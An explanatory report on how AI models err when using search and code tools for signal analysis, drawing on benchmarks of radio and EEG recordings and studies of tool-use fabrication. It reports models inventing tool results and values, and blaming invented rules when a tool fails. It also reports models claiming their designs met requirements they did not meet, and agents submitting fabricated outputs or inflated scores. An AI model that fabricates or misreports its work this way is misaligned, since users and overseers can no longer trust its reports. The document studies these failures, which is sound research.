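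Kolonin and colleagues conclude that the tools are necessary, because models without them had negligible accuracy and a high hallucination rate, but they don't report the figures. The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of calculation, because models without the tools had no market data and could only decline or guess. The result is evidence that models may invent market data they don't have, but a fair test of the tools would also give the prices to the models without them.

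### Search and factual errors

OpenAI has published factual error rates for the same models with and without web browsing. The models answered open-ended questions from two public test sets. LongFact questions require detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore questions require biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 listed every factual claim in each answer and looked each one up on the web. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false, taken from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

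| Questions | gpt-5-thinking, without → with browsing | o3, without → with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 → 0.7 | 5.9 → 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 → 0.8 | 7.9 → 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 → 1.0 | 24.2 → 5.7 |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies, which are full of dates and places that a model may not recall but can look up. It reduced errors much less for broad concepts. On all three sets, the newer model without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing.

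Error rates are higher in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. Its average response contained 7.2 correct claims, which means roughly one false claim for every three responses. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error.

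These rates measure whether claims are true, not whether the model found support for them. The automated grader may accept a false claim if it finds the same mistaken page that the model did. OpenAI had people check the grader's judgments on the ordinary conversations, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed.

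Later system cards are less useful for this comparison. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. A blog post about the launch, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), relays a press report that the model's average error rate was 10.9% and fell with browsing. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of browsing.

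OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, instead of that comparison. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test does not show how much of the improvement came from search. OpenAI also revised some of Astra's results after the launch, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected the health scores because a test had been misconfigured.

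Independent test results are less favourable. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. This figure is a share of whole answers, while OpenAI's main figure is a share of individual claims, so the two aren't directly comparable. If an assistant makes ten claims per answer and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, about 40% of its answers will contain at least one mistake. But misrepresenting the news is closer to making an unsupported claim than a simple factual error is, because an assistant can link to a real article and attribute a claim to it that the article doesn't contain.

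### What carries over to signals

If a model uses a calculator to average 800 numbers, the result is their average, and the remaining doubt is whether an average was the right calculation. A search engine returns pages that may be relevant, and the model has to judge whether a page concerns the right person or machine, whether it is true, and whether it supports the sentence the model is writing. Someone can check a calculation by running it again, but to check a citation they have to read the page and make the same judgments.

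Signal-processing code is much closer to the calculator, because it measures the recording itself. Judging by the results from mathematics and *CAUSALVERIFY*, it should reduce arithmetic mistakes, help little with setting up the problem, and sometimes return wrong answers without an error message. But unlike an average, which is correct by definition, its output can come from a rule that doesn't suit the signal, as happened with the heart-rate method on the necklace.

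The browsing results don't generalize well to measurements, because no web page contains the strongest frequency in an engineer's new recording. A grader would need the recording and its own code to check that number, not just web access. Search can still supply general facts that an analysis depends on, such as the dimensions of a bearing or the normal range of a heart rate.

A mistake in one of those facts can carry into the calculation. In the bearing example, the fault frequency of 107.3 Hz is calculated for nine balls. If the model found a page for a similar bearing with eight, the same formula would return 95.4 Hz. The actual peak at 108.4 Hz would no longer match the calculated frequency, and the model might report that the outer race is undamaged, citing a real page and a correct calculation.

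## Why are conclusions still wrong when code is available?

Code makes only the measurements a model selects. The model still has to work out what a recording contains, choose a procedure for each question, match each result to the right source, and decide what the results mean. Two 2026 benchmarks, one of radio signals and one of brain recordings, show where models make mistakes in these steps. Every model in both benchmarks had signal-analysis tools, so neither shows whether the models would make more mistakes without them.

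### Two hundred radio recordings

*EMRB* contains 200 problems, 40 at each of five difficulty levels. Each problem gives the model a file of raw radio samples containing signals from two to seven transmitters, or emitters. Most recordings last 1.6 milliseconds, at 20 million samples per second. The model has up to 15 turns to run Python, read the output and reason before it must answer in a fixed format.

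A program generated every recording, so the researchers know the true values. Their scripts recovered each answer from the files to within 1%. Another program scores the answers without using a language model, and it gives credit for a number only if the model being tested attached it to the right question, unit and signal.

| Level | What the problems require | Mean of 14 models (%) | Best model (%) |
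|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measuring frequencies, powers and noise | 84.9 | 95.8 |
| 2 | Choosing the right signal-processing method | 72.3 | 88.7 |
| 3 | Working out the properties of a radio link | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| 4 | Analysing three to five signals together | 53.1 | 84.8 |
| 5 | Surveying six or seven signals and designing a system around them | 21.2 | 39.8 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 78.9%, followed by Grok-4.5 with 77.8%. Llama 3.3 70B had the same Python tool but came last with 24.1%. GPT-5.5 made 3.7 code calls per problem and Grok-4.5 made 12.6, so running more code does not explain the top score. Newer models would probably score higher.

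A model could earn many of the level 1 points without measuring the signal. At levels 1 to 3, the prompt opens with a rough scan that gives the number of sources and their approximate frequencies. At level 1, a model could get 12 of the 100 points by copying those frequencies, and another 44 mostly by doing arithmetic on figures in the prompt. On the 39 points that require a measurement, scores ranged from 18.7% to 92.9%. The prompt has no scan at level 4, so part of the drop in scores there probably comes from having to find the signals first.

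Level 5 is hard, but the recordings contain the answers. The researchers wrote about 1,000 lines of conventional signal-processing code that used only the recording and the question, and it scored 75.7%. It skipped questions worth 18 points and earned 92.3% of the remaining points. The best model working unaided, Grok-4.5, scored 39.8%, so most of the points it missed could have been earned. The comparison doesn't show that fixed code is the better analyst in general, because its programmers knew what kinds of question to expect and the models did not.

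### Right numbers, wrong emitter

*EMRB* reports that models rarely failed because they didn't know a formula. At level 1, they usually measured frequencies and powers accurately but lost points by assigning them to the wrong emitter. These are failures of entity binding, which means matching each measured value to the source, channel or time interval it belongs to.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, give a formal definition for agents that do office work. If t is the tool the agent used, t* the correct tool, ê the entity it acted on and e* the one the user meant, then

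$$\text{binding failure} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,t = t^{*} \ \wedge\ \hat e \neq e^{*}\,\right]$$

which equals 1 when the tool is right and the target is wrong. An example is an agent that correctly chooses to send an email but sends it to the wrong Alex. In their tests, agents never chose the wrong tool, but those that acted without first confirming the target acted on the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A check of the tool calls alone would have found nothing wrong.

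In signal analysis, a binding error can spoil a calculation in which every number is real. One level 4 problem asks for the capacity of a radio channel, the most data it could carry per second. Shannon's formula gives it as

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N_0 B}\right)$$

where B is the bandwidth, S the signal's power and N₀ the noise power per hertz. The emitter in question sends 150,000 symbols per second, and a stronger candidate for confusion nearby in the spectrum sends 350,000. If the bandwidth in hertz roughly equals the symbol rate, the right answer is about 1.7 million bits per second. A model that combines the first emitter's power with its neighbour's bandwidth gets 3.5 million. Capacity questions had the lowest average score at level 4, 43%, even though the formula is in every textbook.

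The published example of a level 1 binding failure is less clear-cut. The prompt described a signal sweeping from −9.0 to −5.8 MHz, relative to the frequency the receiver was tuned to. Llama gave the signal's centre as −9.0 MHz, but the true value was −7.41 MHz. The error seems to come from taking the signal's edge for its centre, not from mixing up two emitters.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) suggests why binding, or matching related items in text, gets harder as a list grows. It studied nine open-weight models on sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." The models partly find the matching item by its position in the list, which works well near the beginning and end. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, each linking three items, position explained only about 20% of one small model's behaviour, and the models relied more on other cues. A model reading a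 table of six emitters with five measurements each has to match 30 values to the right emitters and measurements.

A model can also hold the right pairing internally and still write the wrong one. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave small open models eight pairs of words and asked for the partner of one word. When a model answered incorrectly, a simple classifier trained on its internal values found the correct partner about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. In a related test on eight models, shifting those internal values toward the pairing the classifier found raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points.

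These results may not hold for the strongest models. *Slot Machines* (2026) used sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food," in which one word applies to both people's actions. Large open models often answered questions about these sentences incorrectly, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly. Also, none of these experiments used signals.

### Early mistakes and missed sources

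Some wrong answers begin with a single wrong identification. A digital radio signal sends symbols, and its bit rate is

$$R_b = R_s \log_2 M$$

where R_s is the number of symbols per second and M the number of different symbols. A QPSK signal has four symbols and carries two bits with each one, while a BPSK signal has two symbols and carries one bit. If a model mistakes QPSK at 500,000 symbols per second for BPSK, it reports 500,000 bits per second instead of a million. The energy per bit then comes out twice as high, an error of 3 decibels, and the model may wrongly conclude that the link has power to spare. Models rarely went back to check the identification when later values became implausible.

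At level 5, the more common problem was an incomplete list of sources. One question asks the model to design a filter that isolates a particular signal from another that overlaps it. The researchers audited all 560 attempts (14 models on 40 problems), of which 527 scored zero:

| Reason for scoring zero | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The target was missing from the model's list of sources | 427 |
| The target was on the list, but the model chose another signal | 65 |
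| The answer was not in a usable form | 35 |

In 390 of the 427 cases, the model had merged two emitters into one. Their centres were typically 0.3 MHz apart, while each signal was about 0.5 MHz wide, so an ordinary spectrum might show a single broad hump. *EMRB* attributes failures at all levels to models' inability to consistently link evidence to the right entity. This audit suggests a different cause for the hardest question, which is that the model usually failed to separate the two emitters and so had no individual power values to misassign.

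A model can also overlook a measurement that its own code has printed. On one level 5 problem with six sources, GPT-5.5 reported four. Its code had printed a peak at 7.842 MHz, which belonged to one of the two it missed, but GPT-5.5 never recognized the peak as a separate source. Mistakes like this have a large effect on the score because later questions earn points only if the model has identified the signals they depend on. Here, GPT-5.5 lost 43 of the 100 points through the two omissions. The 21.2% average therefore doesn't mean that the models got four fifths of their individual measurements wrong.

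### A survey before and a check after

ReconPilot, a procedure from the same researchers, is designed to prevent both problems without changing the model. It begins with the fixed survey of occupied frequency regions described earlier. The model can then write any code, as before, but must reserve three of its 15 turns for a final self-check for unanswered questions, wrong units, physically implausible values and formatting mistakes.

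| Model | Code alone (%) | With ReconPilot (%) | Level 5, code alone → with ReconPilot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.4 | 70.4 | 16.5 → 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.2 | 74.8 | 28.3 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 34.5 → 48.2 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and level. The exceptions were DeepSeek at level 1 and GPT-5.5 at level 3, which already scored above 91% and each lost about three points.

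The researchers also tested the survey and the self-check separately with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 91.9 | 46.3 | 72.6 | 47.2 | 28.3 | 57.2 |
| Survey added | 94.8 | 87.8 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Self-check added | 94.7 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 70.2 |
| Both added | 94.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 33.1 | 74.8 |

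The survey alone raised the level 4 score by 30.7 points but cut the level 5 score from 28.3% to 11.0%. The map shows where there is energy but not how many emitters produce it. According to *EMRB*, the map led Gemini to list sources it could not separate, and no later step tested the list. Correct but incomplete evidence can make a model's conclusions worse. With the self-check added, the level 5 score rose to 33.1%, about the same as with the self-check alone.

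The self-check also raised Gemini's level 2 score from 46.3% to 83.1%. A review of completeness, units and format is unlikely to teach a model signal processing, so many of the points lost without it may have come from missing or careless answers. The researchers instead interpret the low starting score as evidence that Gemini couldn't choose the right method.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from checking and how much from measuring again. The paper describes the final stage as a review that runs no new code. But in a published run with GPT-5.5, an automatic audit rejected a pair of signals the model had named, and a further call then measured a source the model had missed.

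### Ten tools and recordings of up to 23 hours

Long recordings create a different difficulty because the model has to decide which parts to examine. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. The benchmark has 1,072 items in six tasks. One task consists of factual questions about EEGs, and the other five use recordings lasting from 2 seconds to nearly 23 hours.

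The models in EEGAgentBench did not receive the raw signal. They had ten deterministic tools, which return measurements such as the power in a frequency band or the time and size of a sharp wave. The models had to recognize a seizure from these measurements because they had no trained detector, whereas *EEGAgent* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes networks trained to label each second as seizure or normal.

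No model found most seizures without raising many false alarms. GPT-5.6-sol, which had the best overall score, raised a false alarm on only 17 of the 140 recordings without a seizure, but missed every seizure in 69 of the 140 recordings that had one. GLM-5.1 missed every seizure in only 41 recordings but raised false alarms on 135 of the seizure-free ones, so its alarms were little evidence of a seizure. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the test set excluded the easiest seizure-free recordings.

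The same trade-off appeared in two-second recordings, where the models had to detect contamination from eye or muscle activity. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 99% of the contaminated recordings but correctly classified only 19% of the clean ones. Because these recordings were short, long inputs are not the only cause of false alarms.

Recording length did matter in sleep staging, which requires a label for every 30 seconds of the night. The best model's F1 score, averaged over the five sleep stages, was 0.492 out of 1, and the median model's was 0.208. Of the 29 models, 28 scored lower on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under 8 hours, typically by 44%. Some of this decline may reflect a different mix of stages, since the longest recordings can include many hours of wakefulness.

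Limits on the tools also contributed. A tool rejects any request whose output would exceed 8,000 tokens. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol had to label 1,508 half-minute periods and found that it could get measurements for 240 at a time. Seven calls would have covered the recording, and the benchmark allowed 999. But the model decided that this would exceed its budget and switched to windows of one, two and then three minutes. It still scored well on this recording (0.770), but averaging over three minutes can hide short stages.

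Weaker models often stopped much sooner. The table gives the typical number of tool calls per recording:

| Task | Five best models | Five worst models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding seizures | 12.5 | 3 |
| Sleep staging | 13 | 0 |

A model that never calls the code has no measurements of the night. But more calls don't guarantee a better answer, and strong models may both make more calls and interpret the results better.

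*BrainBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on harder problems in 13 models, each tested both with a set of EEG tools and with free use of Python. Average scores on sleep tasks fell from 91.0 on easy problems to 35.8 on hard ones with the tool set, and from 86.0 to 32.5 with Python. Eleven of the 13 models did better overall with the tool set. Claude Opus 5 did better with Python, scoring 76.3, the highest score in the study, compared with 72.0 with the tool set. A fixed set of tools seems to help most models avoid mistakes but may hold back one that codes well. *BrainBench* tested the models with their optional reasoning modes switched off, so both sets of scores may be lower than these models can achieve.

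### Which of these errors are hallucinations?

Most of the errors in the two benchmarks fit into four groups. Whether each one is a hallucination depends on what the tools returned and what the model then claimed:

| Error | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | The model measures the width of a signal at half its peak power when the question asks for the band containing 99% of the power | No, if the model reports what its code returned |
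| Wrong binding | The model gives one emitter's power as another's | Yes, if the code had labelled the value correctly |
| Missing measurement | The model overlooks a weak emitter, or states a value it never measured | No for an oversight; yes for an invented value |
| Wrong interpretation | The model takes a seizure for body movement | No, if the measurements reasonably suggest movement |

A wrong method can be hard to notice. For one signal in *EMRB*, the half-power width is about 250 kHz and the 99% width is about 325 kHz. If the code calculates the half-power width but labels it as the 99% width, the model's claim rests on a real but incorrect tool output. The wrong sampling rate in the bearing example has the same effect.

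Binding errors are harder to classify because they can happen in the model's written answer or in its code. Suppose the code correctly returns −29 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) for emitter A and −33 dBm for emitter B, but the model writes that B is at −29 dBm. That claim is a hallucination because no output supports it, even though the code did return the number. But if the code measured A's frequency band and labelled the result "B", the output would support the claim. A reader comparing the answer with the output would catch the swap only in the first case.

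The seizure run is an example of wrong interpretation. In an hour-long recording with three seizures, GPT-5.6-sol found the second and third but judged that an early stretch of strong activity looked more like movement. It based this on real measurements of amplitude and frequency. It then examined only the later two events in finer detail, and the lack of a closer measurement of the early stretch probably contributed to the mistake.

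Invented values are the clearest hallucinations. On a level 3 problem in *EMRB*, Gemini 3.5 Flash made two code calls, the first of which printed the size of the data file and the second of which crashed. It then stopped with 13 turns left and reported a rate of 1,000,000 symbols per second. The true rate was 350,000, and this error accounted for 32.5 of the 53 points the model lost. With ReconPilot, the same model made 13 code calls on this problem and scored 85.9 instead of 47.0.

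Models may have done something similar when a level 5 question asked them to recover 32 transmitted symbols. All 560 attempts scored zero, although a conventional decoder recovered the symbols perfectly in 34 of the 40 problems. Of the 503 answers the scoring program could read, 408 contained only four distinct values. The researchers conclude that the models failed to decode the signal and filled in textbook values. Some models may instead have measured the symbols badly and rounded each one to the nearest textbook value, which would produce the same pattern.

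In sleep staging, it is similarly unclear whether a session with no tool calls shows hallucination. If the model labeled the whole night without calling a tool, it invented the labels. But the session may instead have ended without an answer, which the scoring program treats as a night spent entirely awake.

Models can also make false claims about their own results. In the filter question, 15 designs kept between zero and 77% of the target signal, but the models claimed that each kept at least the required 80%. Some of these claims may have come from faulty calculations rather than invention. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when agents built models of gravitational waves. Some agents reported good scores after using the wrong measure or testing on only part of the data, and others submitted fabricated outputs.

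Neither *EMRB* nor EEGAgentBench counts unsupported claims, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the errors were hallucinations. Correct answers can also depend on hallucinations. In the problem where Gemini invented the symbol rate, it also had to give the signal's bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Its bandwidth was too large by about the same factor as its symbol rate, so the errors cancelled out and it received full marks for an answer based on no measurement.

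## Does the model report only what its tools returned?

A claim such as "the heart rate is 75 beats per minute" is based on a tool's output only if the model called the tool, supplied real arguments, received a usable value and reported it accurately. Any of these steps can fail, and researchers have measured how often models then make something up. Most of their experiments used business records or everyday tools such as calendars, not recorded signals. They show what can go wrong in signal analysis, but the rates there may be quite different.

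### The tool never ran

A model can report a tool's result even if the tool never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often thirteen models did this with simulated tools for jobs such as checking the weather and booking medical appointments. It classed a run as fabricated tool use if no tool had returned anything but the answer still reported a result or action that required a tool. The table shows seven of the models.

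| Model | Runs with a tool call (%) | Runs with fabricated tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 0.0 |

These models are now old. The true rates were probably higher, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

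The software that ran the models caused much of the problem. A model was supposed to request an action, wait for the result and then write a final answer, but the software let it write the request and the answer together. When that happened, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no call. In the same software, a model measuring heart rate could request a peak detector and immediately add "Final answer: 75 bpm", and a reader who saw the request might assume that the detector had run.

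The rates therefore depend on both the model and its software. When Qwen2.5-14B used an interface that handles tool calls separately from ordinary text, it called tools in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%. As other fixes, Gurram suggests stopping the model as soon as it requests an action and rejecting any answer that follows an action that hasn't run. Models still differ in what they do when they have no tool result. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 60% of its runs but fabricated a result in only 14.5%.

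A model can get a high accuracy score without reporting only what its tools returned. On ordinary runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on simple text matching because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram also checked the calls and reported values, the score fell to 5.6%.

A tool call in the log doesn't prove that the answer depends on the tool's output. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded during training for using image tools. The model used the tools more, but often gave its answer before calling them.

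There is less evidence from signal data. In *EEGAgentBench*, the sleep-staging runs that made no tool calls may have ended with no answer rather than an invented one. Other agents that analyse brain recordings have reported statistical significance without running a test.

### The tool ran but returned nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when it calls the right tool and the tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional systems, such as what an account's balance is or what a sensor reads. Only a tool could supply the answers. The software forced the model to call the tool and returned the same useless result every time, so retrying didn't help.

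Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave each response one of four labels:

| Label | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no value and says that the tool failed |
| Unfaithful refusal | Gives no value but blames an invented rule or limit, such as not being allowed to see balances |
| Hedged answer | Gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning |

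The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the returned value, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest, and nearly all of these were fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%.

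The rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported that it had failed:

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters | Success | 23.3 |
| Outdated information | Success | 18.6 |
| A response without the needed field | Success | 14.0 |
| Nothing | Success | 8.1 |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5 |
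| A server error | Error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0 |

The two highest rates may look worse than they are, because Sethi and colleagues count a response as a fabrication whether the model invents a balance or repeats the useless output, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A reader would notice the repeated output at once, so the 45.3% isn't the rate at which the model invented believable values.

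An explicit error message doesn't always prevent fabrication either. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks in which one of their tool calls was made to fail. When the computer denied access to a file, the agents admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs, but in 15.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. When the tool returned only part of the data, they did so in 38.3%.

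Some of those answers were errors rather than inventions. One agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half the rows. The agent added up real numbers but treated them as complete. An agent counting irregular heartbeats could make the same mistake if its tool returned only half of a heart trace.

Models have also invented results after failed calls when analyzing signals, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in *EMRB* when it made up a symbol rate after its code crashed. The model could see the crash, so this case is more like the denied file than the redacted balance.

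### Why it helps to name a failure state

Sethi and colleagues then tried to reduce dishonesty with three versions of the prompt. The most effective version required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. The other two told the model to check the tool's output but didn't say what to do if the check failed.

| Prompt | Dishonest responses (%) |
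|---|---|
| Original | 14.10 |
| Original, with an instruction to check the output | 6.54 |
| Instruction to check the output, replacing the one to rely on it | 4.51 |
| Original, with the status line | 0.87 |

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the prompt allows. If a prompt asks for a value and mentions no alternative, a model that finds the output unusable is still instructed to give one. The status line lets it report the failure instead. A language model also builds on the text it has already written, so after "FAILED", an honest explanation is a more natural continuation than an invented balance.

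The status instruction named a failure state, but it also listed examples of unusable output, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and empty results. The benchmark tests these same failures, so the list may explain part of the improvement.

The benchmark also contains no successful calls, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would get a perfect score for honesty despite being useless. Anyone planning to rely on the status line in signal analysis would first need to check how often a model rejects a valid measurement.

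The line does seem to work in other systems. With the standard prompt from CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, the line reduced dishonesty from 28.29% to 6.09% on questions from subject areas that Sethi and colleagues had not used to choose the defence. Software can also read the line. More than 99% of responses marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of those without the line contained fabrications.

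### The arguments were invented

A tool can work correctly and still give a misleading result if the model queries an identifier that doesn't exist. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from a simulated factory. A user asked about defects at the bonding station, and the model, Qwen3-32B, requested the records for station "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The database returned no records, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

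Here the model made two unsupported claims. It invented an identifier, then treated the lack of matching records as evidence of no defects. The tool's output showed only that the database contained no records under that identifier.

Chethan measured the problem by asking a model 72 ordinary questions about six simulated businesses, including an aerospace plant and a warehouse. When the model could enter any text as an argument, it invented 31 identifiers (43%). When it had to choose from a list of valid identifiers, it invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly.

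The paper is inconsistent about what happened after the inventions. According to its text, 27 of the 31 led to empty results, which the model interpreted as "no data available" or "no issues found". But its results table lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions. In both, only 14 of the 72 questions produced a correct result.

The lists came from a detailed description of each business, which also covered regulations and the order of the stations, among other things. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of valid identifiers would probably have prevented most of the invented ones. That is encouraging for signal tools, because a recording usually comes with a short list of channels, and a function that offers only those names as options can't receive a made-up one.

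A list doesn't stop the model from choosing a valid but wrong option. In the bearing example, both 12,000 and 48,000 are real sampling rates in the same collection. In Gurram's experiment, software simulated this kind of error by secretly replacing one argument in the model's first call with a valid alternative, such as a different city. The changed call ran without an error in 277 tasks that the same model had solved without the change, and the model got 186 of them wrong. The models rarely noticed the problem and repeated the call correctly.

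### What an empty or partial result says

The BOND-1 mistake would have been less likely if the database had returned the message "there is no station called BOND-1". In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) used search tools for a historical archive to test how much the wording of a tool's output matters. One tool returned 20 documents from 1920 with the message "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772.

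Three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered questions using the original output and a clearer version of the same result. The table shows how often their answers went beyond the evidence.

| What the original output left unclear | Original wording (%) | Clearer wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100 | 8 |
| How many results it had left out | 62 | 0 |
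| Whether a page number was an estimate | 100 | 20 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100 | 94 |

Some of the clearer versions also told the model how to handle the new information, so the improvement isn't due to the added facts alone. Some of the original errors came from the tools. One tool reported searching the full text when it had stopped after a million characters, so a model that repeated this was passing on the tool's error, not inventing a result.

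The last row shows behaviour closer to invention. Users asked for the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. The models usually presented it as the scan number, even when it was labelled as a document number. Only 7 of 120 answers to the labelled output said that the scan number was missing.

Jeffries didn't test signals, but signal tools produce similar outputs. If a detector searches only the first minute of a recording and prints "no irregular beats found", the model may report that the whole recording has none. Including the searched interval in the output should help. The result for scan numbers suggests that such labels will help less if the user asks for a value the tool never measured.

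### The answer added to a sound result

A model can call a tool correctly, get a correct result, and still make errors when it writes the answer. To study these errors, *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev et al., 2026) assembles 48,741 examples, each belonging to one of five classes. In the illustrations below, a user asks for their heart rate and whether the rhythm is regular, and the tool returns 75 bpm and "regular".

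| Class | Example answer | Unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "75 bpm, with a regular rhythm." | No |
| Answer mismatch | "92 bpm, with a regular rhythm." | Yes |
| Overgeneration | "75 bpm and regular. You slept well last night." | Yes |
| Missing tool | "75 bpm and regular. I have sent this to your doctor." | Yes, if no tool can send messages |
| Undergeneration | "75 bpm." | No |

An incomplete answer can mislead, but it doesn't assert anything the tool didn't return. The overgeneration class is also broader than hallucination, because it includes general knowledge. If the model added that a normal resting heart rate is 60 to 100 bpm, *ToolHACE* would count this as overgeneration, even though it is well established.

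Many of the errors are artificial. Ivanov and colleagues usually took a correct answer and changed either it or the tool's output, so they knew exactly which words were wrong. For example, if 75 is changed to 92 in the output, the original answer no longer matches it.

They also collected 9,163 natural answers from four fairly small open models. Language-model judges identified 2,155 of these as faulty, or about 24%. Roughly a third of the faulty answers only left something out, so about 16% of all answers contained an addition or contradiction. Both percentages are rough, because the final judge reviewed only a sample of the cases on which the first two judges disagreed.

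The researchers then tested how well other models could detect the errors. The figures below are average F1 scores, first for classifying an answer and then for marking the faulty words.

| Detector | Class of answer | Faulty words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted without examples | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on answers based on documents | 72.0 | 44.3 |
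| Small classifier reading Llama 3.2 1B's internal values | 89.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 95.4 | 79.0 |

A small model trained on this kind of error beat much larger models without that training. Training on document-based answers helped much less, so a detector for signal tools would probably need examples from signal tools. The scores for faulty words are hard to compare because they include only examples where the detector had already identified the error type correctly.

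The 95.4 may also overstate how well the detector would do on natural errors. In an early version of the data, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". A detector could recognize these without reading the tool's output. Ivanov and colleagues removed that pattern and another based on answer length, but artificial errors can contain patterns that nobody has noticed.

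The nearest measurement on signals is the one for ECG-Agent, whose replies usually matched the preceding tool output but sometimes departed from it.

### Does reasoning training make models invent more?

Many current models learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes models more likely to hallucinate tools. Their test uses 296 tools, each with a request that only that tool can fulfil. In one version, the model has no tools, and in the other it has a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the tool it needs isn't available.

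| Model | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek (671B), standard → reasoning version | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Qwen3 (235B), standard → reasoning version | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2 (1T), standard → reasoning version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

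The comparison between the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B is the strongest evidence for the argument. Both versions had the same data, rewards and settings, but only one had to write out its reasoning. Hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause.

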